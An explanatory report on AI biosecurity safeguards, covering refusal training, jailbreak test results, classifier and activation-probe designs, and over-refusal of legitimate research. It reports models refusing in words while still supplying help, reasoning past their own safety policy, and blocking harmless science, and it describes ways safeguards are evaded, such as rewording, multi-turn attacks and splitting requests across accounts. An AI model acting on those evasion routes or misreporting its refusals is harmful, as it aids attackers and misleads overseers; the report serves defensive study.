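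The third test involves a value judgment, and the answer depends partly on who makes it. The developer pays for computation and staff, while scientists and their future patients bear most of the harm from blocked research. Everyone shares the risk of an attack. A company can therefore choose safeguards that are too weak because it wants to protect its sales, or block too much research because the harm falls mostly on others.

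### What safeguards cost

The computing power that classifiers use and the amount of legitimate research they block both vary greatly with their design. Users lose privacy mainly through later review, which requires a developer to keep conversations, including those of users who have never asked about biology. Better protection can also mean changing how long a company keeps its records. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal study of how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

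Staff who build safeguards can't build products at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Rojas' *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that in November the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. People who can build a good biological classifier come from the same limited pool of technical staff, though neither move was specifically about biology.

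Delayed release can be the largest burden that safeguards impose. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The statement covers misuse in general, not biology specifically.

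Several reports conflated the release pause with another delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026) distinguishes the two delays in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The training delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends) and the security of its parameters. The release pause applied to models that Anthropic had been preparing to launch, and Anthropic announced no end date for it.

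Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have been less worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But the essay contained several announcements, so the rise may not have been a response to the delay. The share price also doesn't measure what researchers lost while waiting for a better model.

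The pause clearly passes the first test, since the public can't get help with weapons from a model it can't use. Whether it passes the second is harder to judge. Anthropic could have released the new models with very broad blocks, as it had done with Fable 5, and let most people use them for everything else. That would have worked only if the classifiers could reliably enforce even a broad block against jailbreaks. If the classifiers' weakness was that they blocked too many harmless questions, a broad block might have burdened users less than the pause, but if attackers could get past them, waiting was easier to justify. Amodei did not say in his statement which problem Anthropic had found.

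### An example with invented numbers

Expected value offers a way to compare a small chance of a huge harm with a steady everyday cost. It is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For a safeguard, the calculation can be as simple as this:

*Deaths prevented per year = chance of a serious attempt × uplift × deaths if the attack succeeds × share of the uplift that the safeguard removes*

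Every number that follows is made up. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone seriously tries to make a biological weapon with a model's help. An unprotected model raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack kills a million people. The unprotected model then adds 200 expected deaths a year (0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000,000).

A broad filter removes 80% of the uplift, preventing 160 expected deaths. It also delays medical research and costs money, which together do as much harm as 45 deaths a year. A narrow filter removes 70% of the uplift, preventing 140 deaths, but its delays and expense do as much harm as 15 deaths. The table shows the net lives saved under the first guess and three alternatives.

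| Assumptions | Broad filter | Narrow filter | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 115 | 125 | Narrow |
| Attempts are ten times rarer | −29 | −1 | No filter |
| Uplift is ten times smaller | −29 | −1 | No filter |
| An attack kills ten times as many people | 1,555 | 1,385 | Broad |

On the first guess, the broad filter is much better than no filter but is still the wrong choice, because it prevents 20 more deaths than the narrow filter at an extra cost of 30. The second test matters because a developer that compared the broad filter only with having no filter would conclude that it was justified.

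Because the formula multiplies its terms, a tenfold error in any of them changes the benefit tenfold. The evidence for each term is thin. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so people do try to misuse its models in this area, but we can't tell from this how many of them could have gone on to attempt an attack. Even the largest laboratory trial of uplift was inconclusive about whether models help novices. Uplift also shrinks if an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download. An attack might kill a few dozen people or cause a pandemic as bad as COVID-19. If the first three terms could each be ten times too high or too low, the broad filter might prevent between 0.16 and 160,000 expected deaths a year.

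Rare catastrophes add another problem, because the worst cases can dominate the average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a successful attack would kill 100 million people instead of one million. The average number of deaths per successful attack then nearly doubles, to 1.99 million, and the broad filter becomes the better choice. The decision therefore depends on a possibility that most experts would consider remote, and there is no good way to tell whether its probability is 1%, 0.1% or 5%.

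Experience won't correct the estimate either. On the first guess, the broad filter has about a 1 in 6,000 chance each year of stopping an attack that would otherwise succeed, and a less than 1% chance of stopping even one over fifty years. So a useful filter and a useless one would almost certainly have the same record, with no attacks to compare.

All this supports Anthropic's view that it can't honestly state the risk as a single number. But anyone who calls a safeguard proportionate, even without numbers, is assuming something about the same quantities. Writing the assumptions down at least shows where people disagree. Two specialists arguing about a filter, for example, may actually disagree about how often anyone would attempt an attack. The calculation also shows which choices are safer under uncertainty. A change that reduces the burden on researchers without giving attackers more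 help is worth making in every row of the table.

### What the law requires

Of the four sets of rules that bear on these decisions, only the European Union's clearly makes proportionality a principle. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, which treats help with biological weapons as one of these risks. The code calls for appropriate safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Developers that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk, including a margin of safety, and must not go ahead with a model that fails them.

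The code says that efforts to assess and reduce risks should be proportionate to those risks. It also recognizes the precautionary principle, under which incomplete scientific evidence is no reason to do nothing. The two principles are reasonably compatible, since precaution justifies acting before anyone has measured the uplift and proportionality limits how burdensome that action may be, but neither gives a developer a numerical target.

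American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks to include expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The framework must describe the developer's safeguards, but the law does not specify their kind or strength and contains no explicit proportionality test.

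New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Both laws appear to leave the strength of biological safeguards largely to the developer. In principle, a company could set itself a weak target and still comply with such laws, provided it published the target and kept to it.

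## Training the model to refuse, and how well that holds

Refusal training builds protection into the model itself. The models with the best refusal training refuse most people who simply ask for dangerous help. But the training often fails against an amateur who keeps trying, and it protects least against someone who already knows biology.

### How refusal training works

A newly pretrained model has learned to continue almost any kind of text, and it will continue from a dangerous question as readily as from a harmless one. Developers usually train it to refuse in three or four steps.

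Developers start with a written policy that sets out how the model should respond to different kinds of request. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy for biology, the model was to refuse requests that were explicitly harmful or would enable a weapon. It was to answer questions on dual-use subjects, such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, without giving actionable steps. OpenAI also regarded troubleshooting laboratory work as risky, although the vaccine researcher with the failing cultures needs that kind of help.

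Next, people or other models write example answers that follow the policy. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like these more likely.

No set of examples can cover everything users will ask, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and the model learns to produce answers that score higher. The scores often come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard version, the gap between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring one. If a refusal scores two points more than a detailed answer, that chance is about 88%. Helpful answers to harmless questions also earn high scores, because otherwise the model could score well by refusing everything.

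Some developers also train the model to reason about the policy before it answers. In an early version from 2022, Anthropic had a model criticize and revise its own answers using a list of written principles. At the end of 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety policy and rewards it for working through the relevant parts before answering. This should help with requests unlike any of the training examples, but the reasoning can still go wrong. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model noted the safety problem in its written reasoning, wrongly concluded that the request was acceptable, and answered it.

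### From refusing to answering safely

Older refusal training in effect taught models to make a yes-or-no decision about each request. This works when someone asks outright for a weapon, but it works badly for dual-use questions because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question.

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began using an approach it calls safe completions, which focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether the request is. Training penalizes dangerous detail and otherwise rewards usefulness, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can and to suggest a safer alternative when it can't.

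Suppose a grader rates each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for usefulness, and training rewards the product of the two scores. A complete laboratory protocol might score 0.1 for safety and 1.0 for usefulness, giving a product of 0.1. A flat refusal might score 1.0 and 0.1, which also gives 0.1. An explanation of the underlying principles might score 0.9 and 0.6, giving 0.54, so the model learns to explain the principles.

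The vaccine researcher would then learn the common reasons that cultures fail, but not how to fix her own protocol. That is still more than she would get from a refusal. The approach also gives users less reason to lie about their purpose, since the limit on detail is supposed to apply whatever purpose they claim. But how much detail is safe depends on the reader, and leaving out steps mainly holds back novices. A user may also be able to combine several safe answers into an unsafe one.

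SecureBio also found, when it tested GPT-5.5 before release, that some refusals contained much of the answer. In one protein-design task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks. In many of those runs, it went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Counting refusal statements can therefore overstate how much a model withholds. The behavior could be a side effect of rewarding safe alternatives, though SecureBio did not test the cause.

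### Why trained refusals fail

The best-known explanations come from 2023 and 2024, when researchers were studying much weaker models. Wei and colleagues offered two of them in 2023.

Training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to be cautious. The same training rewards it for following instructions and for declining some of them, and a prompt can lead it to follow one it should decline. Developers can't remove this conflict without making the model useless, and they have commercial reasons to favor helpfulness. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

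Wei and colleagues called their other explanation mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more material than safety training does, so a model can work in languages, formats and specialties where it has never seen an example of a refusal. Results from Quan and colleagues fit this explanation. They asked 32 models to design toxin proteins, which meant answering in letters that stand for amino acids rather than in prose. Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and only five refused more than 90%. Quan and colleagues conclude that reliable refusal here takes specific biosecurity training, because general safety training doesn't carry over. That seems likely, although some developers may not want their models to refuse this work, since toxin research has produced useful medicines, including captopril.

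In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training often changes only the first few words of an answer. A model writes in small pieces, each of which depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. If the answer opens some other way, the training may do little to stop the model from giving harmful information.

A later paper, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), gives this idea some support. It tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, none specifically about biology. All four refused every request when they always chose the most likely next word. In normal use, though, models choose among likely words partly at random. Kapoor and colleagues estimated the chance of reaching a harmful answer at 0.4% for one model and 21% for another, a difference that counting refusals would not have shown.

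*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) reports a similar fragility in biology. One small Google model refused 65 of 75 biology prompts in its usual format and none when the format changed. The 65 refusals included at least 13 of the 23 harmless prompts, since only 52 prompts were dual-use or close to hazardous. Two Google models also stopped refusing when limited to very short answers, though they may just have run out of room. This was one person's weekend project on small models, so it only hints at how larger ones behave.

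SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 open answers with a refusal and then help, which complicates the first-few-words theory. All three explanations probably describe real weaknesses, which need different fixes. Training on a broader range of examples can fill gaps in coverage, and training on later parts of an answer can make refusals depend less on the opening. The conflict between helpfulness and caution is permanent, so developers can only choose how to balance the two.

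### What tests in 2026 found

In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. Constantin (2026) relays this result from the Wall Street Journal in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. It is unclear which protections were active, so the failures may lie in the models' training, the companies' classifiers or both.

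The 88% attack success rate in the article's headline matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report, *Proprietary Problems* by Conley and Chang (2026), which covers harmful requests in general and gives no separate figure for biology. Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and extra instructions that a finished product adds, so their results measure trained refusals fairly directly.

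They gave each of 15 commercial models 2,006 single prompts, and made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations across the whole group. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

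Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use. They do show that a model's results on single prompts are a poor guide to its results in conversation. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often over several turns. Amazon's three models did better in conversation than on single prompts.

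In an August 2026 study, Quan and colleagues tested biological requests directly and examined the effect of rewording them. Each of the 631 requests described a toxin for the model to design. They counted a response as a predicted harm only if it answered the request, software judged its protein plausible, and other software predicted that the protein was toxic. Counting refusals would not have been enough, because many models can't write a realistic protein.

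GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the requests as first worded, and its predicted-harm rate was 0.3%. On a separate test of 50 reworded requests, that rate was 52%, so GPT-5 must have answered at least 26 of them. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38.5% to 65.2%, all far above 0.3%.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused every request in its original wording. Quan and colleagues tested commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, so some of these refusals may have come from the developers' classifiers rather than the models. A perfect refusal rate is also not clearly the right goal for toxin design, which has medical uses.

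The same study included a prototype input classifier, trained on 300 toxin-design requests and 300 harmless ones. It caught 98.9% of the original requests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless protein questions. When Quan and colleagues reworded requests to conceal their purpose, detection fell to 92.0%, so the share that got through rose about sevenfold, from 1.1% to 8%.

All the harm in this study is predicted, because nobody made the proteins. A toxin that passes the software checks might not fold, work or reach a victim. Toxins also don't spread from person to person, so the results are weak evidence of how much a model could help with a pandemic pathogen. They are better evidence of how easily refusals fail than of how dangerous those failures are.

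SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April was more favorable. OpenAI had switched off its API-level biology filter for the test, so any refusal came from the model. Three experts with PhDs found that it consistently recognized high-risk requests and gave only brief, general guidance in response. But its caution was uneven. One of the two versions they tested would not write out genetic sequences, but it suggested exact changes to a virus when the expert supplied the sequence. Different wording could also weaken its refusals. SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically, so the assessment covers experts asking fairly directly and does not show how the model would hold up against a determined attack.

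### How well refusals hold for different users

Someone who asks once, in plain words, will usually get a refusal from the best-trained models, but not always. The Decoder reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons in the year or so after summer 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. The report doesn't include the number of people who were refused, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. A casual asker can also choose another model, and most of the models Quan and colleagues tested hardly ever refused to design a toxin.

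Refusal training alone does not reliably stop persistent amateurs. Conley and Chang's results show that attackers can achieve a lot over several turns, even against models that do well on single prompts. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes February 2026 tests by Alice, which examines AI models for dangerous behavior. The tests focused on biology and on attackers working alone, and ordinary conversation was often enough to get dangerous answers.

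The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found much the same outside biology. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, report that its investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for building an explosive or attacking the electrical grid. This took under 12 hours on each platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Developers often guard these subjects less heavily than biology, so the 12-hour figure might not apply to biology safeguards.

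Getting past a refusal also doesn't guarantee good help. In Anthropic's small planning trial, novices using an expert's jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet. In coverage that GNET summarizes, developers similarly argue that published examples of dangerous answers would not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts in that coverage agreed that chatbots don't suddenly make complex weapons easy to produce. An amateur can therefore expect to get some forbidden answers, but may not get dozens of correct ones or be able to tell which answers are correct.

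**Skilled attackers.** An attacker skilled at jailbreaking can find weaknesses faster, and one who knows biology well may not need a jailbreak. SecureBio was concerned that GPT-5.5's general answers could help experienced attackers identify bottlenecks in a project, choose a direction and use biological design software.

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes transcripts from the scientist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI. In the transcripts, chatbots combine sound science with strategic reasoning. Esvelt wants companies to restrict a wider range of biology to approved users. That would address a weakness in safe completions, which omit details a novice would need but still give experts much of what they want. It would also deny many more scientists useful answers.

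### What refusal training adds to classifiers

Training a model to refuse is useful even when the developer runs good classifiers. The model can adjust how much detail it gives, which matters most for dual-use questions, where blocking everything would be excessive and a full answer might be dangerous. Training also covers subjects that no classifier covers, and it keeps working if a classifier fails or doesn't run, as happened with Anthropic's contractor conversations.

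Refusal training and a classifier together can stop more attacks than either would alone. Suppose training stops 80% of attacks and a classifier stops 95% (these numbers are invented). If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the training, 5% get through and the training adds nothing. Real systems probably fall somewhere between. Quan and colleagues found that rewording weakened both GPT-5's refusals and their input classifier, although the two tests used different kinds of rewording.

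Developers could plausibly rely more on refusal training if it improved. Conley and Chang's results suggest that a capable model need not have weak refusals, since Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks far better than Gemini 3 Pro. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded half as often when reasoning was turned on. Qi and colleagues proposed teaching models to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, so that refusals would not depend on the answer's opening words. If training worked well enough, scientists might also face fewer false positives, because the model can use the whole conversation to decide what to withhold.

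Results for GPT-OSS-120B offer some evidence that models can refuse more harmful requests than they do by default. The model refused 2.7% of the toxin requests by default and 94.3% after Quan and colleagues added a general safety instruction. It could evidently identify most of these requests as risky, but its training had not led it to refuse them without the instruction. Its refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 0.4% to 18.2%, so much of the gain came from greater caution in general. The same instruction barely helped with Gemini 3 Flash, whose refusal rate rose from 6.7% to 12.5%.

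Refusals can also get weaker from one model to the next. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original toxin requests, while the later GPT-5.2 refused 42.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 5.2%. Some of this may reflect deliberate efforts to reduce over-refusal or changes in the providers' filters. Either way, developers can't assume that a new model will refuse what the old one did. To restore refusals, they have to change the main model, whereas they can update a classifier separately.

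For now, developers have good reason to use training to set how much detail ordinary users receive, but not to rely on it to stop determined attackers. A developer that wanted to rely on it more would need to show low failure rates on biology with the model's classifiers switched off, using reworded requests and long conversations, and to repeat the test for every new model. It would also have to check the full text of the refusals, because GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and helped in the same answer.

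## Adding classifiers around the model

Developers can update a classifier separately from the main model, and Anthropic published four designs between 2025 and early 2026. The last uses 96.5% less computing power than the first, and testers found it harder to get past. But classifiers mostly assess the text of one conversation, and that text often doesn't show whether a biology request is dangerous.

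### How a constitutional classifier is made

Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, a written set of rules for what the classifier should block and allow. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permitted and borderline. Borderline uses could be legitimate but are also relevant to Anthropic's threat model. The vaccine researcher's question about her failing cultures would probably be borderline.

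*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example of such rules for chemical weapons. The short prohibited list covers obtaining, making and delivering the most tightly restricted chemicals. The much longer permitted list includes school chemistry, soap and fireworks, as well as "increasing concentration when working" and software release systems. The last two are presumably there to stop the classifier from reacting to words such as "concentration" and "release" wherever they appear. The list also includes phishing and hacking into hospitals, because a chemical-weapons classifier isn't meant to deal with other crimes.

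A helpful-only model then writes sample requests for each class, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Other programs vary the wording and language of the samples and generate new attacks, so that the classifier learns to recognize a harmful request in many forms. Sharma and colleagues also added ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors instead of customers. When the rules change, the developer can generate new samples and retrain the classifier without finding real examples of people seeking weapons.

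The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further, in this case to score text for harmfulness. Scoring an answer is harder than scoring a question because users see the answer as the model writes it. The classifier therefore has to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful, and update its score with each new token (a word or piece of a word). If the score passes the blocking threshold, the system stops the answer. But in a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found that in 117 cases (1.17%), harmful information came out before the output classifier intervened.

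A lower blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would accept, then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. They measured false positives on two public datasets, WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. The whole system could wrongly block up to 5% of single WildChat questions.

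An earlier prototype put robustness first and refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, so a usable product needs limits on refusals. But limits measured on everyday chats protect specialists less well, and the added false positives in the 2025 study were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### Reading the question and answer together

Anthropic's original design paired an input classifier with an output classifier that did not see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that exploited this separation. In these attacks, the question and the answer each looked harmless alone but were clearly harmful when read together.

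An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It scores the question first, then rescores the conversation as each batch of the answer arrives. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when it was also given the answer. In human red-teaming, serious failures per attempt fell by more than half.

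The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because the larger model that checked the questions now had to read the answers too. In the old design, a smaller model had checked the answers.

### Saving money with a cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a large classifier. The small classifier flagged about 10% of traffic. It can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users, because a flag triggers a check by the large classifier rather than a refusal.

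The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

*1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43*

The cascade therefore saves about 57%. The small classifier is cheaper to run than the large one, but it accounts for 0.33 of the remaining 0.43, or about 77% of the cascade's cost. Eliminating the large classifier's cost would save only the other 23%, so any further large saving had to come from the screening.

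The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, a bigger improvement than this sum predicts. Much of the rest came from a newer large classifier and more efficient software, which together cut costs about threefold before the cascade saved anything. (Multiplying the two savings gives nearly sevenfold, so the published figures fit together only roughly.)

In a cascade, the large classifier cannot catch attacks that the small one misses, because it never receives them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

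### Reading the model's own activations

The final design replaces the small classifier with something far cheaper. As a language model processes each token, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The model normally uses these numbers once and discards them. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates from them how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

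*pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)*

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, which Cunningham and colleagues took from every layer of the model. In training, the probe learns *W*, a list of weights with one for each activation, and a constant *b*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and *b*. The total, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −2 becomes 12%.

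The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong, and one stray high score could flag a harmless answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens. In an invented example, 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 8. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is about −2.3, which gives 9%. A harmful passage should keep the logits high for many tokens, so averaging lowers its score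 much less. Averaging over many more tokens worked less well. In live use, the probe keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe toward rating that paragraph 50% likely to be harmful, since half the answers that start this way turn out to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. An innocent opening then hardly affects training, while a high score in a harmless answer carries a heavy penalty.

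On about 7,000 stored attack attempts, the best probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as well as the large one. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would be a serious fault in a biology filter that worked alone. In the final system the probe screens everything but passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

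*final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier*

If the probe gave a question 3 and the classifier gave it −2, the final score would be 0.75. With a blocking threshold of 1, the question would go through despite the probe's suspicion. If the classifier gave it 1 instead, the score would be 2.1 and the system would block it. (The threshold and scores are again invented.)

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. This is probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, since their scores on the stored attacks agreed less closely than the two ordinary classifiers' scores. They are not fully independent, however, because the probe learned from labels produced by another constitutional classifier.

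A probe also depends on the model it reads, so a developer has to train a new one for each model. The developer can put an ordinary classifier in front of a new model without changing the classifier.

### Computing cost and refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs on the compute they used and the share of real queries each refused. The compute figures cover only the safeguards and are scaled so that the original pair of classifiers equals 100.

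| Design | Main change | Computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Checked the question and the answer separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Read the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Ran the large classifier only on suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Screened with the model's own activations | 3.5 | 0.050% |

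Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues had reported 23.7% for their 2025 classifiers. Most of that computing went to reading what users sent, which averaged about 19,300 tokens per exchange, compared with about 600 for the model's answer. At 1%, the extra computing is no longer a good reason for a developer to leave a capable model without classifiers.

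The refusal rates are harder to compare. The first three come from each system's first week in service, while the fourth comes from a month-long trial, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations. The systems also protected different models, so the small rise from 0.036% to 0.050% may reflect different traffic rather than a stricter filter.

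Sharma and colleagues reported that their original pair of classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, about five times the 0.073% in the table. Those classifiers targeted chemical weapons, and the 0.38% measures extra refusals, compared with an unguarded model, in 5,000 sampled conversations. The 0.073% is instead the share of individual queries refused by a later pair, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A conversation can contain many queries, so one block has a larger effect on a rate per conversation than on a rate per query.

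The blocking thresholds probably matter most. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifiers refused only 0.1% of WildChat, while the 2025 limits allowed several times as many false positives. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, although an increase of 0.38 points is only 19 of 5,000 conversations, a sample of that size would rarely show a rate of 0.38% if the true rate were 0.073%. When Sharma and colleagues tried their improved method with broader rules that covered biology, its false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The choice of rules and thresholds can evidently change the refusal rate far more than the choice of design does.

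Anthropic says refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about 32%, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the new designs. The 0.05% applies to fairly narrow rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5, not to the much broader block on Claude Fable 5.

### OpenAI's and Google's filters

OpenAI also uses a fast filter followed by a more thorough one, but its fast filter originally checked only the subject of the text. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a fast classifier checked whether each piece of text was about biology. If it was, the text went to a reasoning monitor, a model that works through a problem before giving an answer. The monitor checked users' messages, GPT-5's exchanges with outside tools, and the final answer.

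The monitor sorted biology into three categories. Weaponization covered help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covered help that would meaningfully advance someone's ability to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal was a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covered general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. The public could get only low-risk dual-use help, while vetted customers could also get detailed help with high-risk dual-use work.

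In OpenAI's tests, the topic filter caught 96% of biology conversations, and about 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. The reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a harder test, and about 65% of what it flagged was in the dangerous categories. If both performed this well on the same traffic and their errors were unrelated, about 80% of dangerous material would be caught by both (0.96 × 0.838). The true figure could well be higher, because the harder test deliberately included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor. OpenAI accepted the false positives in order to catch more dangerous exchanges.

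Recognizing a subject is usually easier than recognizing harm, so a topic filter can be fast and simple. But it sends every biology homework question to the monitor that uses more compute, while a filter that looks for harm can let most of those questions pass. A topic filter is therefore better suited to a service where biology is a small share of the traffic.

By September 2026, OpenAI was also reading its models' activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), activation classifiers look for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content in higher-risk uses. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue, so a false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly. The topic filter now uses activations too, alongside an updated version of the older classifier, and a flag from either sends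 the text to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic now have fairly similar systems, in which classifiers that need little compute screen the model's internal state and another model then makes a slower judgment.

What developers choose to block matters more to scientists than how accurately the classifiers block it. OpenAI's examples of restricted help include improving a method for growing a toxin and troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The second restriction would probably rule out help with much influenza vaccine work, however accurate the monitor was.

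Google added API-level refusals in 2026. These could make a large difference, because Gemini 3 Pro's own refusals were weak in Conley and Chang's tests. The benefit depends on which requests the filters cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks.

### What classifiers cannot judge

A better classifier can more accurately identify what someone is asking for, but not why they are asking. If the vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same question, even the model's activations will probably be much the same. OpenAI's categories avoid this problem by restricting high-risk help regardless of its purpose. To treat the two people differently, a developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as a check on the researcher's institute.

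Harmful requests are also hard for classifiers to detect when they are spread over many accounts. An exchange classifier can use everything said earlier in a conversation, but it has no access to what the same person asked elsewhere. Someone who needed 40 answers could ask five questions from each of eight accounts, and each conversation might look like ordinary coursework. OpenAI looks for banned users who return under new accounts. It also gives companies that build products on its models a way to label each of their own users, since it might otherwise see thousands of people as a single customer. If a company won't use the labels and harmful requests keep coming from its product, OpenAI may cut off its access. Under agreements with some business customers, OpenAI keeps no record of the model's answers. It still screens them as they are produced, but later reviewers have much less to compare.

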